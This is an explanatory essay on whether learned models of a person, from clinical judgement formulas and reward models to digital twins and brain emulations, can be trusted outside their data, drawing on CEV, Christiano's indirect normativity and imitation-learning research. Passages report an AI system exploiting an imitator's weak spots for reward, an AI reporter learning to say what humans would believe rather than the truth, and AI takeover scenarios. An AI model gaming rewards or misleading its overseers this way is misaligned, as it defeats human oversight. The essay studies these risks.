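# Can a learned model of a person be trusted beyond the data it was built from?

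## What is a learned model of a person, and what would make it valid?

A learned model of a person is a computer program that outputs what one particular person would do, say, judge or want. It is built from records of that person (choices, survey answers, speech, brain data) rather than from hand-written rules. Psychologists were building simple ones by the 1950s, mostly of clinicians making diagnoses. Economists fit similar models to bargaining and to choices under risk, and researchers now also make them by giving a language model the person's answers to a long interview or questionnaire. People want these models mainly for cases the records leave out, such as a patient the doctor has not seen yet or a question nobody asked. Whether an answer about such a case can be trusted depends on what the program learned from the records and on what someone wants to conclude from the answer.

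### Four kinds of model

The oldest kind is the fitted choice model, a formula that links the features of a case to the person's decision about it. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out the recipe. Show a judge many cases, each described by the same k numbers (test scores, say, or symptom ratings). Record the judgement J on each case, then find the weights that best reproduce the judgements:

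J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

Each X is one number in the case file, and each A is the weight the judge seems to give it. One of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine such numbers. The weighted sum correlated .948 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judge's second round of ratings, made several days later, correlated only .876 with the first.

Psychologists use these formulas to study experts, and economists use them to forecast choices. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reports that machine-learning versions now predict some choices better than the classic economic models. Other researchers fit them to moral decisions, such as which of two patients should get a kidney, hoping to build people's moral views into allocation software. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*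 (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this could work by interviewing people about how they decide.

A reward model takes in comparisons and puts out a score. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training yields a function r(x, y) that scores any reply y to any prompt x. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual assumption, which is that the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

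P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a reply that scores 2 points higher than another has about an 88% chance of being preferred. AI developers then train a language model to write replies that score high.

Most reward models pool ratings from many annotators, so the person they describe may not exist. One rater's 60 out of 100 can mean the same as another's 85. *PEBS* (2026) points out that a model fitted to the pool describes an average rater who matches no actual rater, and it proposes a correction for each annotator. A reward model can instead be fitted to one person. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) framed the approach around one AI agent and one user, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes fitting a separate reward model to each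 annotator so that the models can form a simulated jury.

A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one real person and answers as that person. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the common setup, in which a respondent fills in a long survey and the model uses the transcript to predict answers to questions that the transcript leaves out. Twin-2K-500, a widely used dataset, has 500 input questions and 88 withheld ones for each of over two thousand people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) added two-hour spoken interviews with 1,052 US adults, about 6,500 words per person. Researchers usually don't retrain the model for each person. They put the transcript in the prompt with an instruction to imitate the speaker, so a twin's answers draw on the model's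 general training as well as that person's data. Social scientists want to use twins to try out surveys and interventions before they recruit anyone, and companies and governments want to use them to test products and policies.

An emulation would use measurements of a person's brain to reproduce how that brain works, and the behaviour would follow from that. The people who use the idea here are mainly philosophers and alignment theorists, who reason about what we could learn from such a copy. Hoffman noted that "mental process" can mean either a physical event in the nervous system or just a dependable relation between the information that goes in and the judgement that comes out. An emulation is meant to reproduce the physical event, while the weighted sum and, for the most part, reward models and digital twins are meant to reproduce only the relation.

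### What she does, how she judges, what she values

Suppose a rheumatologist decides whether to move each of her arthritis patients to a stronger drug. Using a few hundred of her past decisions, someone fits a formula that predicts her choice from pain, morning stiffness, joint tenderness and the patient's own rating of how things are going. The formula matches nine out of ten of her decisions on new patients. This is realistic, since *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) reports formulas for real rheumatologists that explained 88% of the variation in their judgements on new patients.

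The formula gets her behaviour right, or nearly, but this is different from capturing her judgement, which is how she weighs reasons and evidence to reach a verdict, including how she notices and corrects her own mistakes. Suppose she undertreats late in the afternoon because she is tired, and most late appointments go to office workers. If occupation is in the file, the formula will learn that office workers need less treatment. It will predict her decisions very well, but it will treat an effect of her fatigue as a rule about which patients need less treatment. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about radiologists, whose errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. A program that predicts a radiologist's reading of an X-ray will copy the lapses along with the expertise, and developers seldom collect data on hours worked.

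Random lapses are different, because fitting a model averages them out. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted a formula to the judgments of each of 29 clinical psychologists, who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their personality-test profiles. The typical formula matched the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the typical psychologist did (a correlation of .31 against .28). The gain disappeared when Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' judgments first and modelled the average, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. A formula can therefore be more accurate than the person it models even though it copies their behaviour imperfectly. The difference here is small, but it shows that predicting someone's decisions is a separate achievement from capturing their expertise.

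Even perfect prediction would not show how she reaches her verdicts. Hoffman gives the example of two formulas, J = X + Y and J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY). They look like different ways of combining two pieces of information, but they give identical answers whenever X + Y is zero or more. If every patient on file falls in that range, the two formulas are equally accurate, even though they would give answers of opposite sign for any patient whose X + Y is negative.

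Doctors' own accounts of how they make judgements cannot settle whether a model of them is valid. In a study by Kirwan and colleagues, rheumatologists' descriptions of their own policies explained only 34% of the variation in their judgements. Two of them shared a department and the same patients and believed that they worked in much the same way, but the fitted formulas showed that one relied heavily on the patient's overall self-rating and the other ignored it. Simple formulas can also miss how a person decides. Half of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation used non-linear rules, such as thresholds that count a feature only past a certain point. A weighted sum can reproduce many of their decisions without containing any such rule.

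A model could also try to capture the rheumatologist's values, the things she cares about for their own sake. If she is slow to prescribe the stronger drug, she may dread its side effects or she may dread the insurer's paperwork, and her recorded decisions would be the same either way. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner had been buying small bags of crisps to keep a weakness for them in check. The pantry detects how fast the bags empty and orders bigger ones. It predicts the owner's eating correctly, but the owner ends up eating more crisps than they want to and is ambivalent about keeping the pantry. Conversely, a model that captured the rheumatologist's values exactly, and nothing else, would mispredict what she does when she is tired.

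### Held-out tests and what lies past them

The training data are the records used to fit the model. In a held-out test, the model's builders keep back some real answers and compare its predictions with them to find out whether it has learned anything beyond the training data. In an ordinary held-out test, these cases come from the same source as the training data. The rheumatologist's next patient, in the same clinic and with the same sort of file, is a new case of the same kind. Extrapolation means using the model on cases unlike those in the training data.

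A good held-out score can mislead even without extrapolation. Predicting the population average for everyone usually gives small errors, so *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) concludes that low average error alone is not evidence that a twin has captured the individual.

The larger problem comes when people take the score as evidence that the model will work on cases unlike those it was tested on. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) retells an old machine-learning parable about this. Researchers photograph empty woods on one day and woods with hidden tanks on the next. They train a classifier on some of the photographs, and it does extremely well on the ones they held back. But it does badly on new photographs, because the first day was sunny and the second cloudy, and the classifier had learned to detect brightness. The held-back photographs had the same difference in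 weather as the training photographs, so the test could not expose the mistake.

Using a reward model to train a language model produces cases unlike those the reward model was built from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this problem the reward-model generalization gap. The reward model learns from annotators' comparisons of replies from one version of the language model. Training then pushes the language model towards replies that score high, and it soon writes kinds of replies that no annotator compared. If annotators preferred longer answers, for example, the scores may keep rising with length well past the point where anyone would want a longer answer.

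Whether two questions are of "the same kind" depends on which features are compared. Park and colleagues withheld each target question and removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, so their twins were tested on new questions. But these were still survey questions, put to the same people in the same study, and most of the answers had no consequences for the people giving them. A test can be demanding in its subject matter without testing whether a model stays accurate when the stakes change or time passes.

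### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Psychologists faced this problem with personality and intelligence tests. Most later work builds on the answer in Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, validity is the degree to which a measure supports a particular conclusion, and a measure can support some conclusions but not others.

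Their example is a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But saying that the test measures proneness to anxiety is a claim about a construct, a postulated attribute that shows itself in test performance but that no single observation defines. The test might instead measure academic ambition. If so, a threat to the students' money should produce a different pattern from a threat to their grades, which researchers can test. Construct validity is the support that such a claim gains from many checks of this kind. Successful predictions about very different things provide more support than successful predictions about nearly identical ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit them all.

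The same test applies to the rheumatologist's formula. It is probably valid for estimating how much of the stronger drug the clinic should order next month, since her tired decisions count as much as her good ones there. It is weak evidence that she cares more about side effects than about speed of relief until someone looks at a case with the same side effects but no paperwork. It is very little evidence that a treatment is the one she would want for herself. The formula is the same in all three uses. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, apply Cronbach and Meehl's framework to digital twins and find them useful only within boundaries that human data have validated. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) likewise separates predicting someone's withheld answers from replacing human respondents in a study.

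When the model and the person disagree, the model may be right. Cronbach and Meehl allow that a measure can become more trustworthy than the standard it was first checked against. People first trusted the thermometer because it agreed with their sense of touch, but nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. It earned that trust through independent regularities, such as samples of one material melting at nearly the same reading every time. Cronbach and Meehl warn that a test developer who trusts the test whenever it conflicts with the best available theory, without doing further research, is on the way to delusion. A builder who overrules the rheumatologist with her own formula needs the kind of independent evidence that supports the thermometer, which a high held-out score against her past decisions doesn't provide.

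### What extrapolation means for a person

A photograph might differ from the training data because it was taken in different weather. New cases for a model of a person can differ from the recorded ones in several ways, and these require different evidence.

A model may be applied to subject matter that its data didn't cover. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a questionnaire on vocational interests, in which most students with high engineering scores were working as engineers 19 years later. They doubted that this success was good evidence for the art or management scores, because those interests may settle later in life. If thirty of the questionnaire's scores had all held up, that would be a fair reason to trust the thirty-first. A formula for a rheumatologist's judgments about arthritis drugs has succeeded on only one subject, which is much weaker evidence that it can predict the rheumatologist's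 view on end-of-life care.

The decisions a model is used to predict can have higher stakes than those it was built from. Much of the data behind these models comes from hypothetical cases, and some accuracy is lost in moving from paper to real life, though the amount varies. When Kirwan and colleagues compared doctors' ratings of real arthritis patients with their ratings of the same findings on paper, a typical correlation was .9. For family doctors ordering tests, the correlation between the model's predictions and what they did in practice was .74. Both are routine decisions, so neither figure covers a higher-stakes one, such as a doctor choosing for her own child.

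People change as their circumstances change, so a model of a person can go out of date. Seven physicians judged the same paper patients twice, a year apart, and their judgements agreed nearly as well across the year (.70) as they did on duplicate cases within one sitting (.76). This suggests that doctors settled in their jobs change little over a year. But a trainee in general practice changed steadily over six months until her judgement policy resembled her trainer's. A formula fitted in her first month would have stopped fitting her because she was learning, which is part of good judgement.

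Last, the person might think for longer. Four of Keswani and colleagues' 20 participants changed an opinion during a single interview, and six voiced uncertainty about their judgements. Philosophers use the term "idealisation" for the improved conditions under which a verdict is supposed to count, such as more time, information or calm. Some proposals in AI alignment would define a machine's goals by what a modelled person would conclude under very favourable conditions. When the subject, stakes or job is new, someone can at least wait for the real decision and compare it with the model's prediction, but nobody can do this for a conclusion that would take the doctor a thousand years to reach.

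## Why would anyone extrapolate a person's judgement so far?

The proposals that depend on a thousand years of someone's thinking come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. They start from the problem that nobody can write down what people want. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this with recognising dog breeds, which people do easily but can't explain to a computer. People don't even agree that they know how to act ethically. Some theorists would therefore tell a powerful AI where to look for the answer ("whatever this person would conclude after ideal reflection") and let it work out what the answer is. This approach is usually called indirect normativity (see the reference page *Indirect normativity*).

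An AI with such a goal would act on a modelled person's verdict, possibly on a very large scale, so a flaw in the model would also be a flaw in the goal.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands over box A hasn't really helped him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Finding it takes a small extrapolation, in which we imagine which box Fred would ask for if one false belief were corrected.

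Suppose that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education. He would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and different possible Freds would reach different answers. Yudkowsky's procedure for deriving Fred's volition from the real Fred would take in a complete readout of Fred's brain state, or an approximate model of his mind, along with whatever else the AI knows. Yudkowsky describes the next step only as "something complicated".

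Under the full proposal, the AI would act on what all of humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, wherever those extrapolated wishes agree. This places heavy demands on the model. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, claiming that Steve hurts people. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve, that the stated reason is a rationalisation, and that he believes hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would reduce the hatred in the model, find that the resulting Fred is horrified by the plan, and leave the murder out of Fred's volition. A formula fitted to Fred's past choices can't be used this way because it has no separate part for hatred that could be reduced. The model also has to cover how people influence one another, because they grow up among others.

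Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable it is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. When the distance is short, anyone can check the extrapolation by telling Fred about box B and seeing that he agrees, but this check fails when the distance is long because he finds the result incomprehensible.

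Yudkowsky recommends caution when extrapolating over long distances, especially about positive instructions. Suppose humanity's distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today can understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If spread and muddle get too high, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. The rule seems sensible, but it only guards against uncertainty that shows up in the model's output, and a model that is wrong about Fred can still give a consistent and confident answer.

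### Christiano's 2012 definition

Where Yudkowsky had "something complicated", Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered a definition precise enough to write down as a program. It works roughly as follows:

1. Record a person's inputs and outputs, meaning what reaches them and what they do in response. The record could include brain-imaging data.
2. Search through possible models for the simplest one consistent with the record, and call it H.
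3. Put H in a favourable hypothetical environment, T, with unlimited computing power and a very long time to work out what to value.
4. Take the value that comes out, U, as the quantity the AI tries to maximise.

If D is the record, then in symbols:

H = the simplest model that reproduces D

U = the output of T when H is placed in it

The online discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* explains that the AI only has to reason about what this enormous computation would produce, without ever carrying it out. Christiano thought that an AI able to reason as well as people do would avoid anything people suspect U would penalize, such as torture, even without knowing U exactly.

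One commenter tested this by replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but doesn't let anyone recover it in practice. The definition still picks out the same person, and people would still expect that person to condemn torture. But an AI couldn't learn this from the formal definition alone. It would have to connect the definition to the real people around it, whom it could watch or question.

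H also has to be accurate for a person in a very strange position. Another commenter compared it to kidnapping someone and making them spend the rest of their life deciding whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years they might be mentally ill, or might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would first make themselves a very pleasant place to work and then create company, perhaps copies of themselves or emulations of other people. He also worried that a person who found computers that powerful would realise they were in a hypothetical situation, which might change their view of how much hypothetical people matter. A third participant thought that organising a society of copies while keeping one's own values from drifting was far too hard for one person.

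No record of an ordinary life contains anything like this. Christiano presented the definition as the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The definition is precise in that it picks out an answer, but that answer may not be the one the recorded person would have reached.

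### Nearer questions about less strange people

A later version drops the lone thinker with infinite computers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is mainly about how to get honest answers out of an AI about things it knows and people can't see, such as whether a burglar has tampered with a security camera. An appendix discusses how to use such answers to guide a powerful AI, supposing someone has found a way to get them. There were two worries about the 2012 definition. An AI might be unable to reason about anything so abstract, and people in such odd circumstances might reach bad conclusions.

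In the new version, a person today compares people they might delegate to, mostly possible versions of themselves tomorrow. Tomorrow's version will have eaten if the AI locks the door and missed a meal if it doesn't. The person prefers to delegate to the one who ate (H₁). The AI then predicts whom H₁ would choose (H₂), and repeats this step for a long time, until it reaches a delegate who has learned enough to judge questions that nobody today can, such as whether some alien form of life matters morally. The AI picks its action by predicting how much this last delegate would like that action.

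Each link in the chain requires only a short extrapolation. Christiano and colleagues don't expect an AI to predict the opinions of distant people in any detail. It mostly needs to keep people safe and gain influence on their behalf, which they can use once they know what they want. This requires much less of the AI than the 2012 definition does, but it also assumes, among other things, that keeping people safe is relatively easy and that people can accept AI systems that mostly wait. The chain might also pass through futures the AI considers very unlikely, and the AI would have had little reason to become good at predicting the people in them.

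Small errors at each link in the chain could still lead to a bad result. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already face it in ordinary life, where today's choices shape the person who will choose tomorrow. They give more attention to cases where something damages the person's judgement without anyone noticing. To protect against clever manipulation, such as an advert that turns someone into a paperclip enthusiast five years later, the AI would consider many futures that look equally good to the person now and distrust a conclusion that almost none of the person's future versions share.

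Christiano and colleagues then give a case where this comparison fails. Suppose people slowly go mad in any atmosphere slightly different from the normal one. Most of the atmospheres the AI considers would then drive people mad, so the comparison would count madness as the proper result of reflection. They would add a presumption in favour of conditions like those humans are adapted to. So the AI needs some idea of what human judgement depends on, which a record of the person's choices in normal air wouldn't supply.

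### Learning an emulation by imitation

Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, starts from the thought that a fast emulation of someone's brain would be a smarter agent that still cares about what they care about. Wyeth splits this into claims about whether an emulation is enough and whether anything else would do, each in a weak and a strong form:

| | Weak | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- |
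| Upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | An emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original |
| Upload necessity | It is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with someone unless it is built around an emulation of them | It is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that isn't an emulation |

Wyeth is confident that weak sufficiency holds, thinks strong sufficiency approximately holds for some people but not all, and finds strong necessity reasonably plausible. Strong necessity matters most here because, if it is true, even an AI that learns its user's preferences by watching them will eventually need something like a full emulation of the user. Nothing less would predict those preferences across enough different tasks.

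Wyeth knows of no airtight mathematical argument for or against these claims, and the case for sufficiency leans on how Wyeth would expect to behave as an emulation. One commenter objected that a person's values shift over ten years anyway, so a copy running much faster would soon diverge. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values change. The commenter was unimpressed, since the people doing the endorsing are the ones who already have the new values. (I think this is a fair objection to strong sufficiency, less so to weak.)

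Without the technology to scan a brain in enough detail, someone would have to train a program to imitate the person. Training adjusts this program, called an imitation learner, to predict what the person did in each of a large set of situations. The hope is that it makes these predictions by simulating the person's brain, since it would then handle a new situation as the person would.

To encourage this, Wyeth would give the learner detailed measurements of the person's brain activity. The learner could take a shortcut by checking whether the brain has already made the decision, so the training should supply increasingly outdated measurements to make it predict further ahead. Wyeth would also train the learner from scratch, so that it doesn't start out much smarter than the person, and in an environment controlled carefully enough that it never has to predict the outside world as well.

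The plan depends on a theory of how imitation learners behave in situations unlike their training data when the person they imitate is also still learning. No such theory exists yet, but Wyeth is trying to develop one and thinks the problem is tractable. A commenter replied that generalising to unfamiliar data is a notorious problem in machine learning and that they had heard of little progress on it. Wyeth answered that generalisation is improving rapidly in practice, which gives some reason for hope about the method but no reason to believe any particular emulation's verdict about a new case.

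### Predicting a person and running one

A simulation of a person puts them in a chosen situation and lets them think, while a predictor estimates what will come next in the world as it is. The two can give very different results, even when both have learned a lot about the person.

Someone who asks a language model for the paper that a certain alignment researcher will publish in 2050 probably wants what the researcher would write after decades of undisturbed work. A good predictor, however, estimates which text is likely to carry that name and date. If it assigns a high probability to an AI takeover by then, the most likely text may be something that an AI wrote in the researcher's name to influence readers. Specifying a world without a takeover doesn't fully solve this. If the predictor gives such worlds a one-in-a-million chance, most of them may be worlds where a nuclear war or an asteroid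 ended alignment research. Asking for next year's paper is safer but yields less research. A partial fix is to simulate the researcher over one short period repeatedly, giving each simulation the notes from earlier ones, and to consult the real researcher occasionally.

Prediction can also be harder than simulation. A program that behaves like the rheumatologist can produce a sentence she might say in a single run. But training an imitator usually requires the probability of the sentence she did say. If that probability is one in a million, a system that could only simulate her would need millions of runs to estimate it. Training therefore favours systems that find the probability without so many runs, and these may be smarter than she is and work quite differently. Wyeth takes this argument from Yudkowsky, who compares the predictor to an alien actress playing a human. The actress's performance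 may match the doctor's in every recorded case, but her behaviour in a new one depends on how the actress works, not on how the doctor does.

Wyeth accepts the argument but thinks it can be avoided. If an agent is deterministic, one run of a simulation predicts it perfectly, so the clever predictor has no advantage. Detailed brain data would make the person's next action much less uncertain, which is the main reason to include it.

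Whether a strong imitator would be dangerous is a separate question. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that it probably wouldn't be. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.

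They also answer six arguments to the contrary. One, again from Yudkowsky, is that predicting well requires choosing what to pay attention to, that the part that chooses must have a goal, and that taking over the world helps with most goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would first have to model its choices as affecting the outside world. In training, its choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to, and a model limited to that computation is simpler and fits everything observed so far.

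This seems like a decent case against one kind of catastrophe, but it gives much less reason to think an imitator's predictions are valid. An imitator could be harmless and still wrong about whether the rheumatologist would change her mind on end-of-life care after a year's thought. Cohen and Hutter's simple argument also assumes that an advanced imitator will imitate well, which is the point in doubt when the situation is new.

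Cohen has since raised a problem with exactly that assumption. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as a model of the person. It gives shorter programs more weight at the start and then shifts weight towards those that predict the data well. Take any model M in this collection, and an event E that has never happened. There is another model, M′, that gives the same predictions as M until E happens and then switches to completely different behaviour. If M′ takes Δ more bits to write than M, then:

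weight of M′ / weight of M ≥ 2^−Δ

If Δ is 10, for example, M′ has at least 1/1024 of M's weight. The two models make identical predictions until E happens, so earlier data can't change this ratio. More data makes it harder to find a simple event that hasn't happened yet, but the difficulty grows extremely slowly.

An imitator acting alone would follow M′ only rarely. Cohen and colleagues describe a danger that arises when developers train a second system to maximise a reward while staying close to the imitator, as they commonly do with language models. The second system can wait for something unprecedented and then do what M′ would do, with only a modest penalty, even if the real person would never behave that way. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model in this way, using Mixtral as the imitator. Mixtral still gave some probability to simple behaviours, and the trained system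 exploited this, with bad but not catastrophic results.

They suggest an imitator that asks the person for help when it is uncertain, based on earlier work in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). With high probability it converges on the person's behaviour after a limited number of questions, and if the person would be extremely unlikely to cause some event, the imitator is unlikely to cause it too. The ideal version takes too much computation to run. The imitator also needs a person who can answer, so it can't help with the thousand-year conclusions.

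### Does fragility expose a wrong model?

Small physical changes to a brain can transform a person. The essay *Human Minds are Fragile* lists LSD, which can convince people that they can fly, and damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, which can make their moral judgements drastically more utilitarian. Commenters pointed out that some of its examples are shaky (many people with damage to the amygdala don't become killers), but the general point doesn't depend on them. If a tiny change to a brain produces someone with different values, a model with a tiny error may be a model of someone else. Specifying a mind could be as hard as specifying values directly, which both Yudkowsky and Christiano hoped to avoid.

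Christiano replied in the comments that fragility makes the job easier. If a small error in the model leads to bad predictions, observing the person quickly rules that model out. He added that a model of a mind should support an indirect instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", rather than define values directly, because recommendations like "when the time comes, ask people" are much harder to break.

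The reply works for the essay's own examples. If a model of the rheumatologist includes the belief that she can fly, comparing it with the real rheumatologist will expose the error within a week. But the reply only covers errors that produce bad predictions in situations someone has observed. M and M′ differ enormously, yet nothing observed before E distinguishes them.

Christiano and colleagues give a less contrived case in their work on eliciting latent knowledge. They imagine training an AI to answer questions about a guarded vault, using only scenes simple enough for humans to be sure what happened. Training could produce a system that reports what the AI knows, or one that reports what a human would believe after watching the video. Both answer every training question correctly, and their answers differ only when a burglar is clever enough to fool the human. The second system has learned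 a different task, rather than a slightly flawed version of the right one, so it makes no small errors that the training data could expose.

The same could happen with a model of a person's judgement. Suppose the rheumatologist changes her mind when she hears a good argument, and that every good argument in her record came from a senior colleague. A model in which she defers to senior colleagues would fit the record as well as one in which she responds to good arguments, but the two would give very different answers about what she would conclude after years of thinking alone. Christiano's 2012 definition selects the simpler model, which might well be the one based on deference.

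A record can also fail to reveal a model's rare errors. Suppose a model of her makes one mistake in every 10,000 judgements. It has about a 90% chance of matching a record of 1,000 judgements perfectly. If she makes 100 judgements a day while reflecting for a thousand years, the model will make more than 3,600 mistakes. Later reflection might correct most of them, as people often correct their own mistakes. But the model would also have to reproduce her ability to correct herself, and a record in which she seldom does so contains little evidence about how she does it.

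## Can data alone settle what a person would want in new cases?

A model can fit a person's record perfectly and still leave new questions open. Suppose the director of a small charity has made hundreds of choices between programmes, none of which could help more than 20 people. She always prefers to help more people, and when the outcome is uncertain she goes by the average number helped. Here are two functions that might describe how much she values helping n people:

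v(n) = n

v(n) = min(n, 20)

The capped function, min(n, 20), equals the number of people up to 20 and stays at 20 above that. The two functions give the same value for every n from 0 to 20, so they fit her record equally well. Even a million more choices involving at most 20 people wouldn't distinguish them, and neither would a held-out test on choices from the same record.

Now someone offers her a choice between helping 20 people for certain and a 10% chance of helping 1,000 (with a 90% chance of helping nobody).

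| | 20 people for certain | 10% chance of 1,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v(n) = n | 20 | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 |
| v(n) = min(n, 20) | 20 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |

The uncapped function strongly favours the gamble, the capped one strongly favours the certain option, and there are many possibilities in between. If her concern stops growing at c people, where c is at most 1,000, the gamble is worth 0.1 × c, which is more than 20 only if c is above 200. Asking her to choose between helping 20 people and helping 30 could rule out a cap at 20 but not a cap at 30. To find out whether her cap is above 200, someone would have to ask her about choices that involve helping hundreds of people.

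Researchers call this partial identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind fits more than one answer. Skalse and Abate (2024) study it in general in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone is trying to achieve from their actions, usually in the form of a reward function that scores what happens. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard assumptions about how rewards lead to actions, the remaining ambiguity does no harm if people use the learned reward in the environment where they learned it, but this guarantee does not extend to new environments.

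One reason data alone can't settle what a person would want in new cases is that only average rewards affect behaviour. Suppose a drug brings either fast relief or lasting relief, each half the time. A doctor who scores fast relief at 10 and lasting relief at 0 expects 5 points from prescribing it, and so does a doctor with the opposite scores. Both will prescribe it equally often. If a new version of the drug brings fast relief 90% of the time, the first doctor expects 9 points and the second expects 1.

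Watching a person in more environments can narrow the possibilities, as asking the charity director about larger programmes would. But another kind of ambiguity remains even when someone knows everything the person would do.

### When the behaviour is completely known

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows exactly how a person would act in every situation in some environment. Further watching would teach this observer nothing. The observer's job is to split the behaviour, π, into two parts. One is a reward function R, which represents what the person wants. The other is a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. The two parts have to reproduce the behaviour:

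p(R) = π

The trouble is that many different pairs do this. Take the rheumatologist from earlier and suppose, to begin with, that she is fully rational. Her prescriptions fit each of these descriptions:

- She wants her patients to get well and is good at achieving what she wants. This is the pair (p, R).
- She wants them to stay ill and always does the opposite of what would achieve it. This is the pair (−p, −R).
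- She wants nothing at all and prescribes out of fixed habit. This is the pair (p_π, 0), where p_π is a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives.

The minus sign in front of a planner means that the planner treats every reward as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Giving this planner the reward −R cancels the two minus signs:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour). Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore puts no limit on what the person might want. Earlier work on corrupted rewards implies that an AI can't rule out serving the person badly by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best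 result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The observer already knows what she will do, so none of this prevents prediction. The difficulty comes in using the model to improve on her behaviour, as Yudkowsky wanted to do by reducing Fred's hatred. The realistic rheumatologist, for example, undertreats late patients when she is tired, and someone might ask what she would prescribe if she made no mistakes. On a sensible reading, she would treat late patients like early ones. But her behaviour also fits a reward function that gives her 1 point for doing whatever she does and 0 for anything else. On that reading she made no mistakes, and the undertreatment should stay. On a third reading, she secretly wants her patients to be ill, and correcting her mistakes would mean harming them.

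### Why simpler explanations don't settle it

These alternatives look absurd, and the usual way to dismiss them is to prefer simpler explanations. Scientists have infinitely many theories that fit their data and mostly manage to ignore the contrived ones. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore add a preference for simplicity, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

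Suppose the shortest program for any pair that reproduces her behaviour is a million bits long. Applying that planner to that reward yields π, so a program for π needs only a few more bits. A few bits more will turn π into the planner that ignores its reward, or into the reward function that gives a point for doing whatever she does. If all this takes c extra bits, then:

length of degenerate pair ≤ length of shortest pair + c

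So the absurd explanations are always close to the simplest ones available. The malevolent bungler is close to the sensible explanation for an even plainer reason, because the two programs differ by a couple of minus signs. (The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and a contrived language could give the sensible pair a very short name. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a language in which operations like flipping a sign are cheap.)

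They also argue that the sensible pair is probably much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how far her behaviour falls short of her aims in every situation. For example, people will pay more for goods after looking at an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what someone wants would have to separate out such effects and get their sizes right. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person's answers can change with the order of the questions. Any particular sensible account therefore includes choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.

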